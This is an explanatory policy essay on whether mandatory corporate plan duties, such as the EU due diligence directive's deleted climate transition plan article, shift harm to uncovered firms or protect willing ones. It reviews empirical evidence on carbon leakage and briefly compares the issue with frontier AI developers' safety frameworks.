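# Do mandatory corporate plans push activity to unregulated firms, or protect the firms willing to act? Carbon leakage, level playing fields and frontier AI

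## What plan duties require, and the two claims about competition

A plan duty legally requires a company to adopt a plan for managing a stated risk. Some laws also require the company to publish the plan or carry it out. The law sets the plan's subject and some of its contents, and the company decides the rest. Legislators tend to use plan duties where companies know more about a risk than regulators do, or where the right measures will change over time. The best-known plan duties cover climate change, and some recent ones cover severe risks from advanced AI.

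Every plan duty applies only to some companies, chosen by size, sector or place. These are covered firms, and all others are uncovered. Opponents of a duty argue that it pushes activity towards uncovered firms, so the harm continues elsewhere. This is called leakage, a term from climate policy for harm that rises outside a rule's reach because the rule lowered it inside. Supporters argue that without a duty, careful companies lose to careless ones. They say a duty creates a level playing field, a market in which competitors bear the same obligation and none gains by neglecting it.

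### Article 22 and its deletion

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024), or due diligence directive, mostly concerns human rights abuses and environmental damage in the operations and supply chains of large companies. Article 22 added a plan duty, which required covered companies to "adopt and put into effect a transition plan for climate change mitigation". The plan had to aim, "through best efforts", to make the company's business model and strategy compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C and with the EU's goal of climate neutrality by 2050.

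The article required a company's plan to set targets for 2030 and every fifth year after that up to 2050, based on conclusive scientific evidence. Where appropriate, the targets had to include absolute cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, both the company's own and those of its energy suppliers and the rest of its value chain. The company also had to describe the actions it planned, including any changes to its products, quantify the investment behind them, and explain its board's role. Every twelve months it had to update the plan and describe its progress towards the targets.

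In recital 73 of the text issued by the Council of the European Union (2024), the legislators described the "best efforts" duty as an obligation of means, not of results. A company could miss its targets and still comply if circumstances had made them unreasonable. A company that already reported a transition plan under the EU's separate reporting rules counted as having adopted one, but like any other company, it still had to put the plan into effect.

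Supervision of the plan's execution looked weak. Article 25 required national authorities to supervise "the adoption and design" of the plan and did not mention carrying it out. An authority could arguably still have pursued a company that ignored its own plan, because Article 24 made it responsible for supervising all of Article 22, but this was never tested.

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed the first "Omnibus", a package of cuts to sustainability law that Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) follows to its adoption a year later. Negotiators at first weakened the plan duty. One 2025 draft from the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments sit, lowered "best efforts" to "reasonable efforts" but kept the obligation to adopt a plan under official supervision. Another Council paper records the presidency seeking a balance between delegations that wanted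 to keep the article's obligations and those that did not. A group of legal academics objected to a proposal to strike the words "put into effect". They warned, in a statement included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU legal academics express concern about the weakening of Article 22 CSDDD*, that disclosure without follow-through might increase companies' exposure to lawsuits. The negotiators' deal of December 2025 dropped mandatory transition plans altogether, in line with the European Parliament's mandate, as the Centre reports.

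The final text is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* of 24 February 2026. Article 4, point 16, reads "Article 22 is deleted". Other points remove the transition plan from the due diligence directive's statement of its subject matter, from the guidance the Commission must write, and from the supervisors' tasks. The due diligence directive therefore no longer obliges companies to produce a plan, although some secondary accounts still state that it does. Those accounts may be based on the Council's drafts, which kept a duty to adopt a plan.

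The legislators explained in recital 47 that the plan provisions were disproportionate, mainly because of the administrative burden on companies and supervisors, and could lead to legal uncertainty. The recital does not mention activity moving abroad. The proposal from the European Commission (2025) came closer to the leakage claim, saying that the different approach of other major jurisdictions "raises questions" about the competitive position of EU companies. But the passage reports no finding on this, and it concerns the reporting and due diligence laws as a whole.

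Article 22 never bound any company. The first companies were due to come under the directive in July 2027, and that date had already been postponed to July 2028, according to an overview from the Japanese exchange group JPX (2025). No ex-post study can therefore measure the article's effects from observed data. The available evidence comes from ex-ante studies, which model effects in advance, and from similar rules.

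### Publishing, adopting, carrying out

The 2026 directive cut the number of companies that must publish sustainability reports, but it did not change the rule that those companies report on their transition plans. A company with no plan can comply by reporting that it has none.

The EU has considered plan duties of three strengths in two years. The weakest requires companies to publish a plan if they have one, and this is the duty that remains for climate. A stronger duty requires them to adopt a plan, which is roughly what the Council's drafts proposed. The strongest requires them to carry the plan out, as Article 22 did.

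Carrying out a plan costs more than adopting one. Adoption takes consultants, staff time and some of the board's attention, whereas carrying out the plan may require new furnaces. A company can meet a duty to adopt without carrying out the plan, but the duty still has some value because it puts a commitment on record that investors, courts and journalists can later hold against the company.

Even if a company has a duty to carry out its plan, it writes the plan itself, so it has a good reason to write an easy one. Article 22 countered this with an outside benchmark, the 1.5 °C limit, and a list of required contents. A law without such a benchmark could merely oblige a company to do what it had already decided to do.

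The AI counterpart of the transition plan is the safety framework, a written plan in which a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Several developers wrote these frameworks before any law required them. Legislators in the EU and some US states have since imposed legal duties relating to them.

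### The leakage claim

Laid out in steps, the claim that a plan duty moves harm elsewhere needs four premises.

1. The duty is costly for a covered firm.
2. The cost differs between firms, so that uncovered rivals bear less of it or none.
3. The activity can move, either because the firm relocates or because its customers and investors turn to uncovered rivals.
4. The activity does as much harm where it lands as it did where it started.

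If all four hold, some of the harm that the duty removes where it applies reappears elsewhere. How much reappears depends on how strongly each premise holds, and the claim fails if any premise fails outright. Neither a water utility nor its customers can move to another continent for lower compliance costs. Factory noise troubles only people nearby, so moving the factory to an empty plain removes most of the harm. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. The European Economic and Social Committee (2024), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, relied on this when it warned that moving industry outside the EU does not reduce global emissions.

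The legal analysis *The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* identifies a gap in the 2024 text that bears on the difference in cost. The directive measured EU companies by their worldwide turnover but foreign companies only by their turnover in the EU, so a mid-sized European company could fall under the duties while a foreign competitor of the same size did not. The analysis treats this as grounds for arguing that the directive makes those smaller EU firms less competitive, but it does not demonstrate that effect.

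EU legislators did not treat every difference between the duties of EU and foreign companies as an injury. Under the 2026 directive, a company may, in exceptional cases, leave information out of its sustainability report if disclosing it would seriously prejudice the company's commercial position. Recital 14 specifies that it is not such prejudice if foreign companies don't have to report the same information.

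Activity could move to less regulated places even if European companies stay where they are. *The Unintended Consequences of the EU Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2024) describes how EU companies might drop suppliers and whole countries that look too risky. Contracts and jobs could be lost, and supply chains could shift towards less regulated places. The harmful activity would then continue with a different buyer. This was a forecast, made before member states had written the directive into national law, and it concerned the due diligence duties, not the climate plan.

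### The level-playing-field claim

The supporters' argument needs three premises.

1. Some firms want to take precautions.
2. Their rivals' neglect deters them, because precautions cost money or time and a rival who skips them gets ahead.
3. A common duty removes the deterrent, because the rivals now have to take the precautions too.

In discussions of AI, the incentive in the middle premise is called racing pressure. A developer cuts precautions because it would otherwise lose to a rival that cuts them. A cement maker that wants to buy a cleaner kiln but fears its competitors will undercut it is in much the same position.

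This argument depends on three conditions. First, some firms must want to take precautions. If none do, a duty may still reduce harm by compelling them, but there are no willing firms to protect. Second, competition must be deterring the willing firms. If customers pay extra for careful products, the law has no deterrent to remove, and some willing firms may prefer that their rivals stay careless. Third, the duty must require the precaution itself. A rule that obliges every company to publish whatever plan it has does little for the cement maker, whose competitors can publish plans with little in them and keep their old kilns.

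The leakage claim depends on the strength of the duty in the same way. A duty that costs almost nothing gives no one a reason to leave, and for the same reason it takes little advantage away from a careless rival. Anyone who argues that a plan duty is too light to cause leakage should therefore be slow to claim that it protects careful firms. The reverse holds for opponents who call a duty a heavy burden and also an empty exercise. (There is a partial way out for both. Paperwork can be costly and change nothing, and some precautions are cheap once everybody takes them.)

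The phrase "level playing field" adds some confusion because people use it for two different comparisons. The first is between companies inside the EU's single market, where, according to European Sources Online, diverging national due diligence laws had raised concerns about the level playing field. A single directive addresses that concern. The second is between EU companies and foreign ones. An industry association that complains the field is not level globally is making this second comparison, and it may be objecting to the same directive. Its complaint is the cost-difference premise of the leakage claim.

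### Why coverage decides

Both claims can be true of the same law at the same time. Suppose five cement makers serve the same market and emit 100 units each (all figures here are invented). Two would like to invest in cleaner kilns, but the other three would undercut them, so nobody invests. A law then requires four of the five, including the willing two, to make and carry out plans for cleaner production. Emissions from the four fall by 80 in total. Some customers switch to the fifth company, whose emissions rise by 24. The leakage rate, which is the rise in emissions at unregulated firms divided by the fall at regulated ones, is 30%, and total emissions fall by 56.

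The opponents were right that business went to the uncovered firm. The supporters were also right, because the two willing firms have now bought kilns that they would not have risked buying while all three rivals could undercut them.

If the law covers only the two willing companies, they lose more customers than before, because three companies can undercut them. If their emissions fall by 50 and those of the other three rise by 30, the leakage rate is 60%. The law also no longer protects anyone, because the two companies that were ready to act alongside their competitors must now act without them, as they feared. If the law covers all five, customers in that market have no uncovered supplier to turn to, so the two willing companies need not fear losing them to one.

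Coverage here means the share of realistic alternatives that the duty reaches. The share of companies or of current output can be a very misleading measure. Under a law that covers 95% of production, leakage may be large if the remaining 5% can expand quickly, and very small if it cannot.

A company's location matters less when a law sets conditions for selling in a territory, because those conditions bind every seller, wherever it is based. Article 22 worked partly in this way, since it applied to foreign companies with a large enough turnover in the EU. Legislators justified this in recital 30 by saying that turnover stands in for the effects a company can have on the EU's market. The remaining due diligence duties still apply to such companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre cites a count by the research group SOMO, which found that the companies above the new thresholds belong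 to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them headquartered outside the EU.

Such coverage still leaves out foreign companies that sell little in the EU, and European exporters will compete with them on unequal terms in third markets. Covering foreign companies also creates diplomatic friction. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, quoted by JPX, the EU promised efforts to change its climate-transition obligations. The Omnibus proposal was already six months old by then, so the promise cannot have prompted the cuts, although it may have made Article 22 harder to save.

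## How carbon leakage works and how much has been measured

Most of what economists know about leakage comes from emissions trading. A government caps the total emissions of a group of plants and issues allowances up to the cap. Each year a plant must hand in one allowance for every tonne it has emitted. Plants can buy and sell allowances, which gives carbon a price. The EU has run such a system since 2005. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) counts 38 systems operating worldwide in 2025, covering about 23% of greenhouse gas emissions. Researchers know which plants are covered and what they pay, so they have far better data for studying leakage than any corporate plan requirement has produced.

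### The leakage rate

The cement example in the previous section used this formula:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the rule ÷ fall in emissions inside it

Suppose a rule leads the plants it covers to cut emissions by 100 tonnes, and emissions elsewhere rise by 15 tonnes as a result. The leakage rate is 15%, and world emissions fall by 85 tonnes. At a rate of 100%, world emissions don't change, and above 100% they rise. If emissions elsewhere instead fall by 5 tonnes because of the rule, the rate is −5% and world emissions fall by 105 tonnes. Economists call this negative leakage.

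Both changes are measured against what would have happened without the rule. Growth in foreign steel output that would have happened anyway is not leakage. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so every estimate depends on a model or a comparison with firms the rule does not affect.

The formula measures emissions, which may not shift in proportion to business. If a foreign steelworks emits twice as much per tonne of steel as the covered one it replaces, each order that moves to it raises emissions abroad by twice as much as it cuts them at home.

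### Five channels

Chen and colleagues distinguish five channels through which a carbon price can change emissions elsewhere.

The competitiveness channel is the one opponents of regulation usually have in mind. A carbon price raises a covered plant's costs. If the plant raises its prices, some customers buy from uncovered producers, who then make more and emit more. If it holds its prices, it earns less, and its owner has a reason to build the next plant elsewhere. Lost customers can show up in trade figures fairly soon, but the shift in building, called investment leakage, may take years to affect emissions. Both depend on who else has a carbon price. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues (2015), which Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through this channel drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the EU's effort.

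The energy channel works even if no company loses a customer. Covered firms burn less coal, oil and gas, so world fuel prices fall and buyers elsewhere burn more.

A carbon price can also lower emissions among firms it doesn't cover, because it rewards companies for developing cleaner processes that those firms may later adopt. This is the main route to negative leakage, but none of the ex-post studies in the review measures it, perhaps because each step from invention to adoption abroad takes time.

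The income channel arises because shifts in trade and fuel prices make some countries richer and others poorer, which changes how much people buy. Economists disagree about whether this raises or lowers emissions that the rule doesn't cover. Karp (2013) argues that it may lower them, whereas Tan and colleagues (2018) find in a model that it raises them.

The fifth channel, internal leakage, can occur within a single country. Many systems exempt small plants, so business can shift to exempt firms in the same sector. Models by Kurz (2024) and by Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggest that these exemptions shift resources to uncovered firms that pollute more. The risk is smaller in sectors such as cement, where a few large producers dominate. Internal leakage can also occur between sectors. When a carbon price makes electricity more expensive, households and firms may burn more fuel themselves.

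The claim that business moves to uncovered rivals concerns only the competitiveness channel and the part of internal leakage that stays within a sector. A carbon leakage rate may also include substantial leakage through fuel prices, which a rule on some other risk might not cause.

### What the models predict

Chen and colleagues searched two academic databases in May 2024 for English-language articles on leakage from emissions trading. They found 79 relevant studies, of which 41 were ex-ante (modelling) studies and 38 were ex-post. They excluded ex-post studies with a medium or high risk of bias, for instance from a badly chosen comparison group, but kept every modelling study because they had no standard quality test for models. This left 64 studies.

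Twenty-five of the ex-ante studies give comparable leakage rates, ranging from −8.25% to 90% with a mean of 27.27%. Chen and colleagues offer the mean only as an illustration, since it averages very different systems and methods. Applying it to a particular law would be a mistake.

They ran a regression on 217 estimates from these studies to explain the spread. For every additional 10 percentage points of world emissions that a system covers, the predicted leakage rate falls by about 4.7 points. This matches the invented cement example in the previous section, where a duty on two firms caused more leakage than a duty on four.

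Models that include a border charge or a subsidy tied to output predict leakage rates about 9 points lower, though they still predict some leakage. The type of model makes a bigger difference. General equilibrium models, which simulate how all the markets in an economy adjust to one another, give rates about 17 points lower than narrower models. Two earlier reviews found the opposite, so this difference may come from the particular studies in the sample.

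Surprisingly, a higher carbon price goes with a slightly lower leakage rate. Chen and colleagues treat the relation as close to zero, which it is per dollar, but over a difference of $50 a tonne the coefficient would amount to about 10 percentage points. The relation is no longer statistically significant when they leave out the general equilibrium models.

The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2026) nevertheless concludes from ex-ante studies that leakage risks will grow as carbon prices rise. Both findings can be right. If doubling the carbon price doubles both the emissions cut inside the regulated area and the rise outside it, twice as many tonnes leak but the leakage rate stays the same.

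### What the measurements show

Ex-post studies mostly test for one kind of response at a time. Chen and colleagues sorted the studies into four groups and pooled the estimates within each.

| Where researchers looked | Evidence pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 13 estimates from 3 studies | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Transfers within a company | 4 studies | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
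| Electricity trade between US states | 60 estimates from 4 studies | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 25 estimates from 4 studies | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no effect. Only the interval for investment excludes it.

Each of these figures describes a change in something outside the trading system, such as imports, electricity generation or the number and value of foreign investments. Calculating a leakage rate would also require knowing how much that change added to emissions and how much emissions fell inside the system. The 0.03 for trade therefore does not mean that 3% of the emission cuts leaked, nor does the 1.07 for investment mean that 107% did.

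Suppose a chemicals company with one foreign subsidiary opens a second because of a carbon price (the figures are again invented). Its number of foreign subsidiaries has doubled, but if the new one emits 2,000 tonnes a year and the company's covered plants have cut their emissions by 50,000, the leakage rate is 4%. If the new subsidiary is a sales office, the rate is close to zero.

Chen and colleagues call investment the main leakage channel. The pooled results show that researchers have detected a response most clearly in investment. But the four groups measure different things, so the results do not show that investment accounts for the most leakage in tonnes.

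**Trade in goods.** Two working papers from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimate leakage rates from past data. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimates a median rate of around 3% and an average of 14%. A minority of cases with high rates pulls the average up, and rates are highest in small open economies and in sectors such as basic metals. The paper uses trade data for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and covers many kinds of climate policy, not just emissions trading.

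Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues compiled the carbon prices that individual aluminium, cement and steel plants faced in 140 countries. In *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk* they estimate that each extra dollar per tonne on the carbon price cut emissions at cement and steel plants by 1.3%. They also give what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope estimate that leakage through trade offset around 13% of the cuts. Both papers leave out leakage through fuel prices, so their leakage rates should be lower than those of models that include it.

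A company can also keep its factory and buy more of its carbon-intensive inputs abroad. Wang (2025), in *Carbon leakage through supply chain adjustments*, looked at what European industries bought from eight emerging economies after unexpected tightenings of EU carbon policy. The share of carbon-intensive inputs from those countries rose by about 0.2 percentage points, peaked after two years and then fell back. Wang did not calculate the emissions involved.

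Multinationals already have plants in several countries, so they should be able to shift production more easily than most firms. Dechezlepretre et al. (2021) examined the regional emissions of 1,122 multinationals between 2007 and 2014, 261 of them covered by the EU emissions trading system. The study found no evidence that emissions had moved out of Europe, even in energy-intensive companies.

*Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, by Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), did find such a shift. They object that the data behind the earlier result come from a voluntary survey of mostly large public firms, which may underreport. They mapped almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals and used geographical data to estimate emissions around each site from 2010 to 2019. When a multinational's exposure to European carbon prices rose by one standard deviation, a measure of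 the typical difference between firms, emissions around its African sites rose by more than 2%. France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not. Emissions around French-owned sites in Africa then grew about 2.4% more than those around German-owned sites.

These percentages are not leakage rates either, because they don't relate the African increase to the European cut. Emissions around a site may also include those of its neighbours. Still, the work weakens the case that multinationals do not shift emissions, a case that relied heavily on the survey data.

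California's trading system and the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a joint system of several US states, put a price on emissions from power stations. Electricity is the same product wherever it is generated, and the grid crosses state lines, so when covered power stations become more expensive, utilities can import electricity from neighbouring states without a carbon price. In the studies that Chen and colleagues pooled, coal-fired generation outside the covered states rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The estimated rise in other generation, much of it from gas, was larger but very uncertain.

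Caron and colleagues (2015) had predicted a leakage rate of 45% for California. Evidence from electricity fits the models better than evidence from goods trade does. It also shows that a border gives a covered firm little protection when an uncovered neighbour has spare capacity and can deliver immediately.

**Investment.** D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, studied where companies covered by the EU system chose to build new plants. The 2022 working-paper version covers about 4,000 firms and their investments between 2005 and 2012. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti estimated how heavily each firm's output depended on energy, calculated what it would pay for carbon in each possible country, and compared these costs with where it built.

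Carbon prices discouraged investment in Europe, most of all for the heaviest polluters, but the amounts were small. If the average price had been €30 a tonne instead of €13.52, a firm investing abroad would have been 0.1 percentage points less likely to choose an EU country. The EU would have lost €443 million of investment over the whole period, roughly 1% of the total implied by the paper's other figures. The effect on emissions could be more significant because, by the same estimates, an investment could emit up to 15 times as much in a country with no carbon price and cheap coal and oil.

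Koch and Basse Mama studied German multinationals and found that only a small group increased its investment outside Europe because of the EU emissions trading system. These firms were in industries with less capital tied up in heavy equipment, not in the sectors that the EU had classed as at risk of leakage. In Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, Koch said the effect was particularly small in energy-intensive sectors, where relocation is expensive.

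Some of the movement may also be temporary. Anaya Longaric, Di Nino and Kostakis (2024), in *The effects of the Emissions Trading System on European investment*, found that a jump in carbon prices temporarily diverted investment in new plants away from Europe. They modelled a 25% jump, which is large by past standards, and cautioned that actual effects had probably been considerably smaller.

### Why models and measurements differ

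Models and ex-post studies cover partly different kinds of leakage. A model of the world economy can add up leakage through every channel. An ex-post study usually compares covered firms with similar uncovered ones, so it cannot detect leakage caused by a fall in world fuel prices, which affects both groups. But many models assume that capital cannot move between countries, which rules out shifts in investment, the response that ex-post studies have detected most clearly.

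Ex-post studies can also miss leakage because their data are too coarse. When D'Arcangelo and Galeotti replaced each firm's own energy dependence with the median for its industry, the effect of carbon prices on investment was no longer statistically significant. Most studies of goods trade use industry-level data, which may partly explain their null results. Recessions and changes in demand also affect trade far more than a modest carbon price does, so a small effect is hard to detect.

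The policy also cost firms less than the carbon price suggests. To discourage relocation, the EU gave exposed industries most of their allowances free. Up to 2012, both industry and power stations received more than they needed, according to Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026), and free allowances have covered over 90% of industrial emissions. A steelmaker with enough free allowances has no carbon bill, although it can still profit by cutting emissions and selling the allowances it doesn't use. Many economists therefore doubt that the early results are good evidence of what a full carbon price would do.

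Free allowances may explain little of the low leakage. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti also estimated that if the EU had given these firms no free allowances, investment in the area would have fallen by €73 million, or 0.17%. If that is right, nearly all the firms would have stayed anyway. But the estimate comes from years when the carbon price averaged €13 a tonne. Bruegel cites a projected price of around €150 for 2030, more than ten times as high, and the EU is phasing out free allowances in some sectors. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how firms would respond at that price.

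Some evidence suggests that leakage grew as the system tightened. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* (2022) covers the stricter phase from 2013 to 2020 and reports both investment leakage and carbon leakage, contrary to research on the earlier phases. The earlier results are reassuring about a mild rule with generous exemptions, but they can't rule out more leakage under a stricter one.

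### Leakage at five dollars a tonne

China's regional pilot systems suggest that even a mild rule can cause leakage. They charged an average of about $5 a tonne, yet within three or four years researchers found that covered firms were directing investment to regions without a system, both in China and abroad. Two of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed also found that covered firms shifted emissions to uncovered sister firms.

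An inefficient plant emits more for each unit it produces, so the same carbon price per tonne adds more to the cost of each unit. Paroussos and colleagues argue that countries with inefficient energy use respond more strongly to carbon prices for this reason.

Moving may also have been unusually easy. A company that shifts production from one Chinese region to another keeps the same currency and faces no tariffs, and if it has a sister firm there, it does not need to build a plant. For investment abroad, Yu and colleagues (2021) point to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and investment, which lowered the costs and risks for Chinese firms. Expectations could matter too, because a company choosing a site for the next thirty years will care less about a pilot's current carbon price than about the policies that might follow.

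Chen and colleagues do not test these explanations against each other. Evidence from Japan shows that a regional boundary alone does not cause leakage. Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also run local trading systems, and Sadayuki and Arimura (2021) found that companies covered there cut emissions at their uncovered sites as well, which is negative leakage. Chen and colleagues suggest that energy-saving practices spread within the companies. A firm with plants on both sides of a boundary can use the uncovered ones to avoid the rule or apply there what it learned from complying, and the carbon price alone is not enough to predict which it will do.

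## Can a duty to plan cause leakage?

A carbon price applies to a plant. If the owner sells the plant, the buyer pays the same price per tonne, but if the owner moves production to a country without a carbon price, it stops paying. A plan duty applies to a company. Article 22 required a plan covering the company's whole business, so a steelmaker that moved a furnace from Belgium to Algeria would still have had to count the furnace's emissions. If the steelmaker sold the furnace to a firm the duty didn't cover, the furnace could keep running in Belgium with no plan covering it.

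Evidence that carbon prices push production across borders therefore doesn't directly apply to a duty to plan. Such a duty is more likely to change who owns a harmful activity, or which companies the law covers, and the plant may stay where it is.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

Writing a plan costs a cement company the same whether it makes one or two million tonnes next year. The plan doesn't raise the cost of making another tonne, so it gives the company no reason to turn down orders or produce elsewhere.

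The costs are also small. A 2010 US rule requires listed companies to check whether certain minerals in their products finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Once companies had tracing systems in place, complying cost an average of €30,000 to €70,000 a year, according to the EU Tax Observatory's *Supply Chain Due Diligence*. The higher figure is about 0.005% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €1.5 billion. A climate plan could cost ten times as much without making it worthwhile to move a factory.

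Carrying out the plan can raise a company's production cost per tonne, for instance if it has to switch fuels. The company may then lose orders to rivals the duty doesn't cover, as it would under a carbon price, or look for a way to escape the duty.

Disclosure laws complicate this division. They require only that a company publish its emissions, yet several of the studies below find that emissions moved as a result, probably because investors and campaigners read the figures and press the company to lower them. A duty to publish a plan can therefore have some of the effect of a duty to carry it out, if someone with influence over the company reads the plan.

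### Shifting production within the company

Companies shift emissions between their own plants when a rule covers only some of the plants. *Real Effects of Climate Policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2021) studied California's carbon market, which started in 2013. It followed 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed US firms from 2010 to 2015 and compared firms that could raise money easily with firms that could not.

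The firms short of money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to plants in other states. Emissions at their plants elsewhere rose by 29% relative to those of firms with no Californian plants. Their total emissions rose by as much as 21%, so this group's leakage rate was above 100%. The well-financed firms showed no measurable response in California or elsewhere.

A firm short of capital can't pay for every profitable project, so a modest extra cost in California was enough to make its plants there a lower priority. Bartram and colleagues put that cost at the equivalent of a 9% rise in the firm's taxes. These firms also tended to have similar plants with spare capacity in other states, so they could shift production without building anything.

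Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Exporting Pollution*, looked at the same behaviour across national borders, using emissions that 1,970 large listed firms had reported country by country between 2008 and 2015. Firms whose home country's environmental policy was one standard deviation stricter emitted 29% less at home and up to 43% more abroad. The increase abroad offset only part of the cut, leaving their total direct emissions about 14% lower. That estimated reduction halved when Ben-David and colleagues included emissions from outsourced work, for which the data were poor. The figures also come from a voluntary survey, the kind of source that Känzig, Marenz and Olbert criticised for possible underreporting, so the true increase abroad may be larger.

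Neither result transfers well to a plan duty, because both studies concern rules that stop at a border, while a company-wide plan would include emissions in Texas or Turkey. A law that required a plan only for a company's domestic sites would recreate the Californian problem. The same kind of firm may respond to a plan duty, though. A company short of capital has the strongest reason to avoid carrying out an expensive plan, and selling a plant would also raise cash.

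### Selling the plant

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, examined what happens to pollution when a plant is sold. They matched 888 sales of polluting US plants between 2000 and 2020 to the toxic releases each plant had to report to the federal environmental regulator.

Pressure on the owner did lead to sales. After a publicly reported environmental incident, such as a fine, a firm's likelihood of selling a polluting plant rose by 1.3 percentage points, almost doubling the average rate. Pollution at the sold plants then changed no differently than at plants that kept their owners. It also didn't fall at the buyer's or seller's other plants, so the sellers were not selling dirty plants to clean up the rest.

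The buyers were under less scrutiny. They were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately held, and less likely to have an environmental rating. Many were already the seller's suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. The sellers received better environmental ratings and told investors more about their green policies.

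If the sellers had been covered firms and the buyers uncovered, the leakage rate on these sales would have been about 100%. The pressure fell on the owner and ended for that owner with the sale, as it would under a plan duty. But the pressure came from bad publicity, not a law, and the pollutants were toxic chemicals, not greenhouse gases. Sales also remained rare. These figures imply an average rate of about 1.4%, so most polluting plants stayed with their owners even when the rate nearly doubled.

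Berg, Ma and Streitz estimate in *Out of sight, out of mind* that divestments after the 2015 Paris Agreement moved assets emitting 369 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to new owners. The sellers were mainly large European firms under pressure from investors, and the study found no evidence that these firms did more to cut emissions in other ways. The estimate measures emissions that changed owner, not an increase in world emissions. It does suggest that a European law aimed at large companies would take effect in a market where such deals are already familiar.

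Whether selling a plant helps a company meet its plan depends on how emissions are counted. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most companies use to measure emissions, a company that sells a significant plant must also subtract that plant's emissions from its baseline year, so the sale produces no apparent progress. Article 22 contained no such rule of its own. It did call for value chain targets where appropriate, which would have covered many sales like those Duchin and colleagues describe, because a plant that still supplies its former owner remains in that owner's value chain. A plant would drop out of the plan if it was sold to a buyer outside the value chain and had no further dealings with its former owner.

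A similar problem arises with fuel sales. In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal declined to order Shell to cut its customers' emissions by a fixed percentage, partly because other sellers could replace Shell's sales.

### Handing the work to suppliers

A company can also keep its plants and outsource the dirtiest stages of production. A 2013 United Kingdom rule offers a good test of this because it required listed companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but not from their suppliers. Deng, Hung and Wang (2024), in *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, compared 321 of these companies with 522 similar ones elsewhere in Europe from 2008 to 2018.

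The UK companies' reported emissions fell relative to the others, while their suppliers' estimated emissions rose by 4.3%. That rise roughly cancelled the fall, because suppliers usually emit far more than the company itself. Most of the supplier figures were unreliable estimates from a data vendor, so Deng and colleagues also checked the direct emissions of listed suppliers. These rose at the UK companies' foreign suppliers but fell at their British ones, which also had to report. An earlier study of the same law, by Jouvenot and Krueger, found no change in supply-chain emissions, though it used a smaller set of companies.

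Extending a duty to the supply chain should discourage such outsourcing. The model in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Is the Global Impact of Mandatory Climate-Related Disclosures?* (2023) predicts that firms outsource when they must disclose only direct emissions, and that they outsource less when they must also disclose indirect ones. *Real effects of proposed scope 3 disclosures* (2025) finds that affected firms cut their imports relative to others after the US financial regulator asked for comments on climate disclosure in March 2021, which made a duty to report supply-chain emissions more likely. Some of these firms appear to have brought production in-house. Article 22, with its value-chain targets, was closer to this broader kind of rule than the British rule was.

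But a company that is legally responsible for its suppliers can also drop the risky ones. In June 2020, a newspaper revealed that Germany planned a supply chain law for firms with at least 500 employees. *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025) compares the customs records of firms just above that size with those of firms just below it. Within six months, the larger firms' average imports of a product from high-risk sources had fallen by up to 23%, mostly because they stopped buying from those sources altogether. The change was too small to show up in the average firm's total imports.

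Germany's law first applied to companies with at least 3,000 employees, and later to those with at least 1,000, so many of the firms that cut ties were reacting to a duty that never applied to them. What happened at the suppliers they dropped is unknown, but if those suppliers found less demanding customers, the harm continued.

The US minerals rule offers a rough measure of such rerouting. Exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the affected region fell by 76% across most trading partners. The EU Tax Observatory attributes about 24% of that fall to trade diverted through opaque jurisdictions, which re-exported the minerals to countries where suppliers of US companies operate. This resembles a leakage rate of 24%, but it measures trade in minerals rather than the violence whose funding the rule was meant to cut off.

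### What happened under the French plan duty

France's duty of vigilance law is the closest existing law to Article 22. Since 2017 it has required the largest companies to publish and carry out a plan for preventing human rights abuses and environmental damage in their operations and supply chains.

Marchal, Abdelsalam and Steglich (2026), in *How Due Diligence Shapes Firms’ Imports*, compared companies by how much they bought from countries with high human rights risks before the law. Those that bought more were already reducing these imports and kept doing so afterwards, so the law had no measurable effect on where they bought. A study by Durach and Wang, summarised by ESCP Business School, likewise found that the number of suppliers stayed broadly stable and that companies did not relocate their supply chains. Companies that implemented the law more thoroughly had higher costs at first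 and larger efficiency gains later.

The leakage claim assumes that regulation is costly to the firms it covers, and that assumption looks weak here too. *The French duty of vigilance law* (Reinsberg and Steinert, 2025) analysed 11,504 French firms and found no evidence that the law had hurt the performance of those it covered.

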